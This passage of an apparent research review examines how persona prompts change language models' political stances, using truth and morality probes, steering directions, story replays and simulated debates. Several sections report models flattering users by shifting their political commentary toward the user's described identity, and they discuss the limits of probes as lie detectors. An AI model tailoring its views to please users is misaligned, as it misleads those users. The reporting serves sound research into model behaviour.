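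The companies' political evaluations mainly concern models' default behavior. For its evaluation of October 2025, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions based on American party platforms and cultural issues, with five political framings of each topic. Bućan and colleagues write that this evaluation covers political refusals, uneven coverage of the two sides and emotional escalation. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a digest of a news article, connects the timing with an executive order in July that barred "woke" AI from federal contracts. According to the full article, a user can still prompt a general-purpose model into any political role, and OpenAI's changes make ChatGPT less likely to behave like someone with strong political opinions. Anthropic's evaluation, from November 2025, compares how several companies' models respond to paired prompts.

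A model could do well on tests of even-handedness whether it will state a very wide range of positions or a very narrow one. It might argue forcefully for every ideology on request, or decline all such requests equally. Counting refusals helps distinguish these cases but doesn't measure how far a persona can move the model.

Models also don't follow their developers' published rules perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against those rules, mainly using a judge model from the same company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules and scored lower on some important ones, including the rule about political manipulation.

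Even if a model followed rules like OpenAI's perfectly, its scores on the Political Compass Test would probably change little. The proposition about racial superiority might well conflict with the rule on hateful content, and perhaps a few others would too. Omitting an answer changes the score about half as much as reversing an extreme one, so if a model playing an authoritarian refused five of the 43 social propositions, its social score would move by a little over one point. The authoritarian-left personas that Debevc and colleagues tested missed their corner by far more than that, because they took the libertarian side on many propositions that a model could answer without breaking any rule on this list.

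## What changes inside a model when it takes a persona

A persona prompt changes the activity inside a model as it processes a text. Researchers can record this activity with and without the persona, which is useful because answers alone can't show whether the persona changes more than what the model says. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that a model may base its output on anything in the prompt, so even clever prompting can't separate what it "really thinks" from the role it is playing.

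### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer takes these lists as input. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 entries.

To build a truth probe, a researcher runs several hundred true statements and as many false ones through the model, and saves the activations at one layer and one token. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights that best separate the two groups:

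score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Suppose a model had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, the probe's weights were 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and b were −0.2. The score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.9, which makes the probability 71%. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a statement's activations lie.

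If the probe sorts new statements correctly, the model's activity contains information that separates true statements from false ones. The model may not use that information, which may reflect something other than truth. People tend to write true statements more often than false ones, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track likelihood or coherence rather than belief.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to identify the factual answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was opposite day and it should answer everything wrongly. After two example questions, the probe classified the wrong answers as factual. It had apparently learned to detect the answer that the conversation called for, which is normally the true one.

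This matters for persona studies because a persona often calls for a different answer from the one the model would otherwise give. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. A mismatch between a probe's result and the model's output is also hard to interpret. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) note that some researchers had taken such mismatches as evidence that models lie, and ask whether they can arise in other ways.

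### Falsehoods that Darwin believed

Sturgeon and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing two kinds of falsehood. They gave 15 historical personas to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they generated 240 false statements, half of which the person would have believed and half of which the person would have rejected. Darwin would have accepted that an ether carries light waves, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both statements are false, so if the persona changes their scores by different amounts, the difference should come from what Darwin would have believed.

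Prompting alone made the models answer in character, but less fully on questions about outlook than on questions about identity. When asked about its name, birthplace and occupation, Llama answered as the character 100% of the time. On broader questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, a judge model scored its answers 59 out of 100 for staying in character. Further training on 300 in-character answers raised that score to 87.

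To compare probe scores across models, the researchers put them on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

On the calibrated scale, a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. The lift is how much a false statement's score rises. Another test measured whether a model would stand by a false claim after the challenge "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

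| Further training | Lift, Llama 3.3 70B | Lift, Qwen 3 8B | Llama stands by the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14% |
| Character training | +0.124 | +0.089 | 62% |
| Training that caused broad misalignment | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56% |

Character training is a longer procedure that starts with a short description of the character's voice and outlook. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit the description, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. The last row comes from models that the team had trained on bad medical advice. This narrow training also makes models give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

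The models trained only on in-character answers easily gave up the character's false beliefs but defended the true ones 65% of the time. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, a model playing Darwin stays in character as it withdraws the claim about the ether, admitting that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

The three rows aren't fully comparable. Elsewhere in the paper, the figures for character training appear as gaps between the two kinds of falsehood, not plain lifts. The +0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, which moved more than the other 11 categories. Averaged over all 13 categories, some of them harmless controls, the lift in Llama is only about +0.11. So the probe results don't firmly establish that the last row involves a deeper change than character training, though the challenge results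 do distinguish the first row from the other two.

The paper shows the lift from prompting alone only as a bar in a chart, without giving a number. The closest printed figure on the calibrated scale is for Qwen 3 8B, where prompting produced a gap of +0.033 between the falsehoods the persona would have believed and those it would have rejected. The gap was positive for only 9 of the 15 personas.

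### The gap of 0.86

The paper reports a gap of +0.86 for Llama under prompting, and the gap was positive for all 15 personas. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), that would be a very large change and would contradict the conclusion that role-play hardly alters what the model represents as true.

But the gap is a difference between two changes:

gap = change for believed falsehoods − change for rejected falsehoods

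It can be positive even if both kinds of falsehood move away from "true". That is what happened in the figures printed for another layer of the same model:

| Statements | Change in raw score under prompting |
|---|---|
| Neutral truths | -2.38 |
| Falsehoods the persona would have rejected | -1.88 |
| Truths the persona would have accepted | -1.61 |
| Falsehoods the persona would have believed | -0.91 |

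The gap here is −0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97. Every kind of statement moved towards "false", including plain truths, and the persona's own errors moved least. The general fall probably doesn't reflect doubt about everything, because changes in a prompt's format can shift all of a probe's scores together. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore rely on comparisons between statements.

The +0.86 also seems to be in the probe's raw units, although the paper doesn't label it. For the models trained on in-character answers, the corresponding gap is +0.93 in one table but only +0.08 in a chart that shows a different layer on a calibrated scale.

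Part of such a gap can arise without a matching persona. In a related test, the team replaced the persona prompt with 32 biographical questions and answers about the character, which produced a gap of +0.88 in Llama. The same amount of biography taken from the other characters produced +0.67, and unrelated encyclopedia facts produced +0.33. (In Qwen, the unrelated material produced no positive gap.)

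The raw gap isn't trivial, though, because a relative movement of 0.86 is a fair part of the roughly 1.5 raw units that separate the era's true beliefs from its false ones on the probe with no persona. The table also uses a layer where Llama's probe sorts true from false no better than chance once statements appear in chat format, whereas the probe does well at the deeper layer that gave +0.86. The calibrated figures and the retreats under challenge support the conclusion better than any argument about the size of the raw gap, but neither includes a printed result for prompting in Llama.

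A second probe helps explain how the model can play Darwin without treating the ether as real. It was trained to separate the falsehoods a persona would have believed from those it would have rejected, and it was right 95% of the time. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the model's activity represents "what Darwin would say" separately from "what is true", as one would expect of a model playing a character.

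### Liberal and conservative personas

Kozlowski and colleagues used much shorter prompts and got much larger changes. Each persona was a single sentence, either "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican." They ran the main analysis on Llama 3.1 8B and repeated it on seven other models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers first looked at how the model arranges ordinary words. To build an axis between "good" and "bad", they took ten pairs of words with opposite meanings, subtracted the activations for one word in each pair from those for the other, and averaged the differences. They built 33 axes this way, including one from liberal to conservative, and measured where 9,493 common words fell on them.

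With no system prompt, a word's position between liberal and conservative was unrelated to its position between good and bad (a correlation of 0.02). Under each persona, words nearer to that persona's political label were also nearer to "good", with a correlation of 0.75 for the liberal persona and 0.79 for the conservative one.

The changes were similar in all eight models and resembled the differences between two simple word models that the team had trained, one on liberal and one on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The team also pushed Llama's activity along one axis while it rated words on another. The differences between the axes under the two personas predicted the differences in its ratings fairly well (0.69), so the rearrangement does affect the model's answers.

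The team then trained probes without any persona and kept them fixed. They trained the truth probes on 9,192 statements based on Wikipedia, with controversial subjects removed, and the morality probes on 8,000 ordinary actions, such as telling a supervisor honestly about being sick or lying about it. They made three types of each probe: one used all the activations, one used a few features from a sparse autoencoder, and one was built from the activations for words such as "accurate" and "false".

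The personas made little difference to the accuracy of the truth probes on ordinary statements. Accuracy was 94% to 99% with no persona and mostly stayed in that range, except that the probe based on autoencoder features fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

On contested statements, the same probes gave very different readings depending on the persona. For factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the probe that used all the activations gave a median probability of "true" of 86% with no persona and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median was well below 50% for all three probes. The effect was clearest for conservative moral stances on subjects such as abortion and gun ownership. In Llama 3.1 8B, their median probability of being "acceptable" ranged across the three probes from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under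 the conservative one.

The scores for conservative factual claims changed less. They were higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, but many of the claims still counted as untrue. This matches the model's tendency not to deny climate change under the conservative persona.

### Readings that flip during a conversation

A system prompt isn't necessary for this kind of change. After the opposite-day result, Lampinen and colleagues trained a better probe, using examples both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to track factual answers whatever answer the instructions called for. They then replayed conversations in which a chatbot gradually takes on an unusual role, and measured the probe's margin for a set of questions:

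margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the other answer)

A positive margin means that the probe sorts the answers correctly, and a negative one means that it has them the wrong way round.

In one conversation the chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell, from 78% to 0% on questions related to the chakra conversation but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

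The most telling test used a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one insisting that they are conscious and the other denying it. The readings reversed each time the model switched sides. A position that reverses every turn is hardly a belief, and Lampinen and colleagues interpret the result as role-play.

Stories had a much weaker effect. When the model had apparently just written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the readings on that subject barely changed. A story about a conscious language model with the tested model's own name changed the readings somewhat more, but still less than the conversations did. Strange content in the prompt therefore isn't enough to produce the flip. The transcript has to show the model speaking as the character, although conversations written by a different model worked about as well as its own.

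The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so the internal readings followed the role most closely in the larger models. The team tested only a few conversations. It also read the activations after the answer had already appeared in the text, so the results don't show that these representations cause the answers.

### How far the studies disagree

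The three teams' findings conflict less than they first appear to. Sturgeon and colleagues found that personas barely change what a model represents as true, while the other two teams found that personas can reverse it.

All three found that ordinary facts remain stable under a persona. Probe accuracy is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because it depends only on which side of 50% each statement falls. Suppose a persona adds 2 units to the score of every statement. A settled falsehood that starts at -5 goes from a probability of 0.7% to 4.7%, so the probe still classifies it as false. A contested claim that starts at -1 goes from 27% to 73%. Both scores move by the same amount, but only the contested claim crosses 50%. (The conservative moral stances did move by at least 2 units, the distance between 21% and 67%.) Sturgeon and colleagues measure movement directly, so their small figures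 for settled falsehoods are better evidence of stability than high accuracy is.

Where each team read the activations probably matters more. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the last token of the statement, when the model has only just processed it. Kozlowski and colleagues read them at the last token before the reply, when the model's activity has to prepare that reply, and Lampinen and colleagues read them at the word "yes" or "no" itself. Readings taken closer to an answer could be more influenced by what the character is about to say or has just said.

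Kozlowski and colleagues provide some support for this. When they averaged activations over the whole prompt instead of using only the last token, the differences between the personas' axes kept the same pattern but were about half as large. But Sturgeon and colleagues also placed each statement in the model's own turn, as if the model had said it, and report no significant change in their results.

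The choice of models can't explain much, because both of the larger studies used Qwen 3 8B and closely related 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

The remaining difference between the studies is in the claims they tested. Whether the ether exists is a settled question of fact, but on abortion a morality probe may have no fixed answer to detect, only whether the speaker approves. The studies don't conflict on moral questions, because Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test their personas on any.

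Contested factual claims lie in between, and there a conflict remains. The conservative persona left many false or doubtful conservative claims on the "untrue" side, as Sturgeon and colleagues would expect. But it also pulled liberal claims below 50% on topics including climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic, and some of those claims are presumably well-established facts. To find out why, researchers could give one model both sets of personas and both sets of claims, and read the same probe at the end of each statement and again just before the reply. If where the probe is read explains the conflict, its readings for both the voter fraud and ether claims will barely change at the end of the statement but will change just before the reply.

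A truth or morality probe trained on the default assistant is a poor lie detector for political personas. If a model playing a conservative condemns abortion, the probe may classify the condemnation as "acceptable", but that result would reflect the character's judgement and would not show whether the model has a judgement of its own.

### Directions from left to right

Other researchers look for political position rather than truth. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three 7-billion-parameter models to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians, the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president. They recorded the activity of the models' attention heads, small components that carry information from one token to another. Llama 2 has 1,024 of them.

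For each head, the team trained a probe to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on voting records and runs from -1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). On politicians left out of the training, the probe for the best head in each model produced a ranking that correlated with the real one at about 0.85. More complicated probes did no better, which suggests that the models represent this scale as a simple direction.

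The same probes, trained only on politicians, also predicted the slant of news outlets when Llama 2 wrote in their style, with a correlation of about 0.80. The models had apparently learned a general scale from liberal to conservative, not just a list of names. Kim and colleagues could make a model's essays more liberal or more conservative without changing the prompt, by changing the activity of the most predictive heads.

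*The Amplifying Mirror* derived its partisan direction, which could reverse Llama's stances, from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe gave a randomly chosen Republican tweet a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. When asked directly, the model named the right party for only 64.4% of the tweets. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets have no political content, but the model seems to contain more information about party than its answers show.

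The model continued the prompt "Medicare for All would" with praise for fair and universal coverage after a push to the left along this direction, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. The direction also affected some prompts that weren't openly political. The model recommended Portland and Seattle as the best places to move to after a push to the left, and Oklahoma City and Tulsa after a push to the right. Its advice on buying a car didn't become more partisan.

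The control is imperfect. Pushing the model left and pushing it right both made it oppose the repeal of Obamacare, though in different styles. A push to the right also made it defend adding judges to the Supreme Court, the opposite of the expected effect. Using a single left-right axis may be part of the problem. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues warn that one axis can mix up different political concepts, and they instead learn separate directions for several dimensions. That method would be more useful for extreme personas, since a left-wing authoritarian and a left-wing libertarian might look much the same on an axis built from American party labels.

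### The direction away from the assistant

A political persona also has to replace the default Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of pushing a model along what they call the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates this default from other roles.

One experiment used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models usually play while still describing themselves as an AI. After a push away from the Assistant, they more often took on the character completely. Qwen 3 32B, playing an economist, normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but after the push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes shifted Llama and Gemma towards mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the role.

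When the team also pushed two base models towards the Assistant end of the axis, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists or consultants and less often with a religious purpose. Post-training apparently built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters already present in the base model.

Some of the roles and traits are relevant to politics. In both Gemma and Llama, "zealot" was among the five roles least like the default assistant, and in Gemma "moderate" was among the five traits most like it. To play a convincing radical, a model may therefore have to move away from the Assistant as well as towards the right place on the political scale. If it only moved on the political scale, it would state the requested position in measured, qualified terms, much like the softened villains and authoritarians of the role-play studies. This is a guess, but researchers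 could test it by comparing each political persona's position on the Assistant Axis with how far its answers fall short of the corner.

### Whether a direction is a view

A political direction in a model behaves more like an adjustable scale than like the model's ideology. Kim and colleagues could find their direction only because the models can speak for both Elizabeth Warren and Rand Paul. A model needs such a scale to imitate either of them well, so the scale's existence gives no reason to think that the model prefers one end.

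If the model returned to the same setting under many unrelated roles, that would be better evidence of a view, though the setting could still belong to the Assistant persona. Zhang notes in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that it remains unclear how these internal representations contribute to a model's decisions.

*The Amplifying Mirror* describes an attempt to delete the model's partisan direction entirely. Afterward, the model gave a plain biography of Bernie Sanders, but it still leaned left on Obamacare and right on Medicare for All. The remaining leanings could come from elsewhere in the model, from other political directions that the probe missed, or from later layers that rebuild the deleted signal, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Whatever their source, leanings in both directions are poor evidence of one underlying ideology.

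The experiment never varied who the user was, so it doesn't establish the paper's interpretation that the direction represents the model's picture of its user, which the model reflects back. The direction could just as well represent the imagined writer of the text. The probe was trained on tweet authors, and the prompts were mostly sentence openings, which the model often continued like a news article, sometimes with an invented byline. Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, which changed only the description of the person asking, is much better evidence that models adapt to their users.

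Kozlowski and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's default answers generally matched its internal activity. With no system prompt, their probes classified most liberal stances as true or acceptable, and the model tended to endorse those stances and challenge conservative ones. The hidden-view reading predicts a mismatch, so this result counts against a suppressed conservative view in that model, though not decisively. If the probes partly track the answer the model is about to give, they would agree with its answers even if it were concealing something.

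There is some direct evidence that a model can store a stance as a fact about a character. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes further training on invented documents, which state that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though the claim is false. Afterwards, the model acted as if it believed the claim only when the system prompt identified it as Qwen3. The effect was smaller for harmful beliefs. A commercial model's default politics could work the same way. If so, a prompt that replaced the Assistant with a left-wing authoritarian would switch them off.

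## What models do in role over a story or a debate

A prompt that replaces the Assistant with another character may change the opinions a model states without changing how it acts. For example, a model playing a revolutionary can say it would seize the newspapers and then, when given the chance, only ask the editor for a meeting. A questionnaire would record only what the model said it would do, so researchers study conduct by putting the character in a situation where its choices have consequences and comparing what it does with what the same model does without the persona.

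### Replaying a story without the persona

Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on 20 English short stories from 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, after checking that none of the models could recall them. They stopped each story 50% to 70% of the way through, and a language model wrote a card for each main character with its traits, values, relationships, private knowledge and goals. A single model then played all the main characters from there, while another model simulated the world around them and decided the outcome of each action. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus each played the cast of all 40 stories, for a total of 240 replays.

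A judge model picked out 3,846 decisions with something at stake, such as whether to forgive someone or to steal. It placed each action on a five-step scale:

- **Yield:** give way or drop a plan.
- **Hold:** wait, watch or put off acting.
- **Press:** pursue the goal by ordinary means.
- **Oppose:** openly refuse, accuse or make demands.
- **Cross:** use force, threats, theft or deception.

The judge also read the card and the situation, without seeing the action, and named the step that the persona called for, sometimes accepting a neighbouring step as well. The team then reran each decision without the card, leaving only the basic facts about the character and everything that had happened so far. The model's choices in these reruns show its own willingness, the w in the earlier formula.

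A character might act like the default because the model had lost track of the persona. To check for this, the team interviewed each character at five points in the story and kept the answers out of the story. On a 100-point scale, the six models averaged 87 to 91 for knowledge, 89 to 95 for relationships and 93 to 96 for traits and values, and scores typically did not decline over time. GPT-5.5 still averaged about 79 without a character card, because the story reveals a good deal about its characters. The team excluded characters who failed a minimum standard, which left 2,824 decisions for the analysis.

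The published rates for GPT-5.5 divide its decisions like this:

| | Action fits the persona | Action doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Same step without the persona | 69% | 6% |
| Different step without the persona | 17% | 8% |

The 69% in the top left are decisions that followed the persona but were not visibly changed by it. For example, a woman whose card says she always helps her neighbours gives water to one who asks, but the model also gives the water without the card. An ordinary test of faithful role-play would attribute the whole left column, or 86% of decisions, to the persona.

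The default action was already acceptable about three times in four, and the persona changed the action to a fitting one in between 7% (Gemini) and 18% (DeepSeek) of decisions. In one replay, for example, Kimi confronted people about a town's water shortage when playing a shopkeeper's daughter, but waited or approached cautiously without the persona.

These figures probably understate the personas' effect. Removing the card leaves in place the earlier scenes, which the model wrote with the card. If a character has confronted everyone so far, the model will probably have them confront the next person too, even without the card.

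### How cautious the characters were

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model sets a ceiling on how far its characters will go. At about one decision in six, the default action was weaker than the persona called for, and at about one in ten it was stronger. These figures describe the model with its persona removed, so they don't show how often a character in role held back. A breakdown by step does:

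| Step the persona called for | Share of decisions | Took that step | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. Weighted by the share of decisions, characters in role did less than the persona called for about 7% of the time and more about 10% of the time. The 20% in the bottom row is the main evidence for a ceiling, but crossing a line is the highest step on the scale, so a character who should cross one can only miss by doing less. Characters told to yield missed even more often, by doing more than the persona called for.

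Errors by the judge would produce some of this pattern, because when the correct label is at the end of a scale, any wrong label is closer to the middle. The judge agreed moderately with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.54 for the step the persona called for and 0.71 for the action taken. The three annotators, who were also the paper's authors, agreed with one another no better than they did with the judge.

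The models still showed some signs of caution. Where the persona called for crossing a line, they crossed it 66% of the time without the persona and 80% with it, so the persona overcame part of their reluctance. GPT-5.5 followed the persona in these cases only 64% of the time, compared with 79% to 87% for the other five models. The resistance reading predicts such a difference between models, and the result is similar to the softening of villains in the fiction tests.

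The endings look more cautious than the individual decisions. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories settled their central conflict. In one script, a secretary accepts a deal that saves her cousin, but in all six models' replays she neither accepted nor refused it.

Much of this could come from the simulation. In 102 replays, the story was still developing when it reached a limit on rounds or time. Another 118 ended when a referee model declared a standstill after two rounds without material change. The same model ran the simulated world in every replay. The characters also pursued only their own goals, whereas an author steers a plot towards an ending. These problems are less likely to affect the comparison of single decisions, because the model faces the same situation with and without the persona.

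The scale measures how hard a character pushes, whatever the cause, and none of these choices is a political opinion. It is more like the share of "strongly" answers on a questionnaire than the side those answers favour. A model that softened every character equally would pull both left-wing and right-wing personas towards the centre. That wouldn't explain why the authoritarian left is harder to reach than the authoritarian right. A political version of the experiment could give a left-wing and a right-wing minister the same chance to close a hostile newspaper, then repeat each decision without the persona.

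### Characters who don't act on their words

Claude Sonnet 5 played a character called Isolde, whose card places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 for traits. At the point in the story where her card called for force, she backed away from using it, and the model did the same without the card.

Across all the characters, personas with higher trait scores were no more likely to change the model's actions (rank correlations for the six models ranged from -0.22 to +0.09). This is weaker evidence of a gap between words and actions than it seems, because the trait scores were clustered near the top. Also, a persona that calls for what the model would do anyway won't change its actions, even if the trait score is high.

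Other simulations have found such gaps more directly. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) used the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, who can return some of it. Models' predictions of how their personas would behave didn't consistently match how they then played them. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, surveyed agents built on nine open models and then had them talk to each other. The conversations followed the broad trends suggested by the survey answers, but failed closer tests.

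A model can say what its role calls for but fail to act on it, even if it isn't resisting the role. For example, a model playing a ruthless tycoon may negotiate badly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used persona prompts to give agents different priorities and had them play social dilemmas. Agents with similar priorities could still act differently, because they differed in how well they planned, how consistently they chose and how strongly they reacted to earlier moves.

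### Debates between assigned partisans

A debate also tests whether a model keeps to its persona when others argue against it. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. It used GPT-3.5 and two small open models, so its results describe an earlier generation of models. The team generated life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats and had these personas debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American", often took part. After each round, the agents privately rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

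The unaffiliated American barely moved, and the partisans drifted towards it. On every topic except immigration it started on the Democrats' side, so the Republicans moved the most. The same drift occurred when the researchers left the American out. Two Republicans debating each other also became more moderate, whereas British voters in a comparable experiment became more polarised when they talked with their own side.

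A simpler explanation for part of this could be that agents give way to their partners too easily. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 697 groups of four Americans discussing a controversial topic, then simulated the same people with language models. The spread of private opinions within a group, measured as a standard deviation on a six-point scale, fell by 0.10 among the people and by 0.34 among agents run on Llama 3.1 8B. After the model was trained further on the human discussions, the spread among its agents fell by only 0.06.

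Suppose, with invented ratings, that a Republican starts at 2, the American at 7 and a Democrat at 9, so the average is 6. If each agent moves 30% of the way towards the average, they end at 3.2, 6.7 and 8.1. The Republican moves most and the American hardly at all. Taubenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern, but in this example it comes only from the starting positions.

Agreeableness can't explain the shift in pairs of Republicans, though, since two agents who move towards each other leave their average where it was. The team also trained one model on 2,000 answers that the model had written as a Republican. Afterwards, the partisans' ratings moved in the Republican direction, although their life stories were the same. This is the best evidence that a model's default affects the partisans it plays. But the training changed the whole model, so it may have altered how the model plays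 every role without creating a default that pulls characters back during a debate.

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues repeated the experiment with five newer models, most of them small, in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). Republican agents still generally shifted towards the Democrats over ten rounds, while Democrats and neutral agents mostly stayed put. Some of the shift depended on the researchers announcing that it was time for closing statements. Republicans moved left in those statements, but hardly moved at that point without the announcement.

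The retest suggests another reason why pairs of Republicans become moderate. One of the two typically dropped its persona and argued the other side, perhaps because a debate normally has two sides. However, Taubenfeld's team had tried the word "conversation" instead of "debate" and saw no significant difference. When a neutral agent joined two partisans of the same party, the partisans' attitudes sometimes hardened, as people's attitudes do in echo chambers.

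Studies from 2026 found more mixed results. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates in which one model supported a proposal and a different model opposed it. The models were assigned only a side on one question, with no party affiliation or life story. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften whichever side they had, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout, but it also leaned towards support when it had no assigned side, so its consistency isn't evidence against a pull towards a model's default position.

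In *Physics of Agents* (2026), groups of agents exchanged views on political statements for eight rounds. Of the groups run on GPT-4o-mini, 30% leaned right at the start and 37% at the end, so they moved against the model's initial lean. Among groups run on a small Gemma model, the share leaning right rose from 75% to 96%. A long conversation does not always cause drift. *PoliticsBench* (2026) took eight models through four stages of role-play, and no model's political score changed by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale.

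The leftward drift of Republican agents may also depend on who is arguing with them. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that several model families adopted left-leaning users' positions more readily than right-leaning users'. If that tendency carries over into role-play, a Republican agent will concede more to a Democratic agent than the reverse, even if both are equally faithful to their personas at the start.

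Newer models playing a role often soften their positions when they argue with others. But the direction of the shift varies with the model, the partner and the make-up of the group, so an agent's shift is poor evidence of its model's default position.

### Playing a conservative and answering one

A prompt can tell a model to be a conservative or tell it that its user is one. Batzner's team got almost the same answers from both kinds of prompt, but a larger experiment in August 2026 shows that the two kinds have different effects.

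In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news events. In one event, stricter air-quality rules bring investment in renewable energy but raise costs for manufacturers. Some prompts described the user as one of nine American political types, some stated an opinion in the first person, and others did both or neither. Three judge models scored each comment from -10 (left) to +10 (right).

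All 13 models shifted towards the side they associated with the user, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The most responsive moved by up to 9 points. Models that reacted strongly to a description of the user tended to react weakly to a stated opinion (a rank correlation of -0.76), so a test that uses only one can miss a model's sensitivity to the other. The description sometimes outweighed what the user said. When a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-wing policy, GPT-OSS-120B's comments moved 6.8 points to the right.

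The team then gave five of the models a political persona of their own. The persona accounted for 11% to 25% of the variation in the scores, but for at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's description or opinion moved them. The persona changed a model's starting point, and the user moved it from there by roughly the same amount. For example, if a conservative user moves a model from -2 to +2 when it has no persona, a conservative user will move the same model from -5 to about -1 when it plays a left-wing activist. Persona studies that never mention a user may therefore be measuring the character's answer to whatever kind of user the model defaults to.

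The prompts may exaggerate the effect of describing the user. They told the model that its analysis was for a user with a certain background, and that it must not mention that background. A model could reasonably take this as a request to tailor its comments. The scores are also approximate, since the judges' ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.63 in a check of 100 responses.

A model's behaviour can change quickly from one release to the next. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 on abortion in February 2026. On a scale where 0 was the most anti-abortion position, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. When the researchers tested Grok 4.3 in July, the pattern had changed, and they couldn't tell from outside whether the company had intended the change.

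A user's identity can also affect what a model does. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) examined AI agents that cite sources in their answers and keep a memory of the user. When the memory identified the user as a Republican, the first three sources shifted to the right. The shift was about as large as swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. Of the six models tested, only GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed a statistically clear shift. Identifying the user as a Democrat had a smaller effect in the other direction, possibly because the sources already leaned left.
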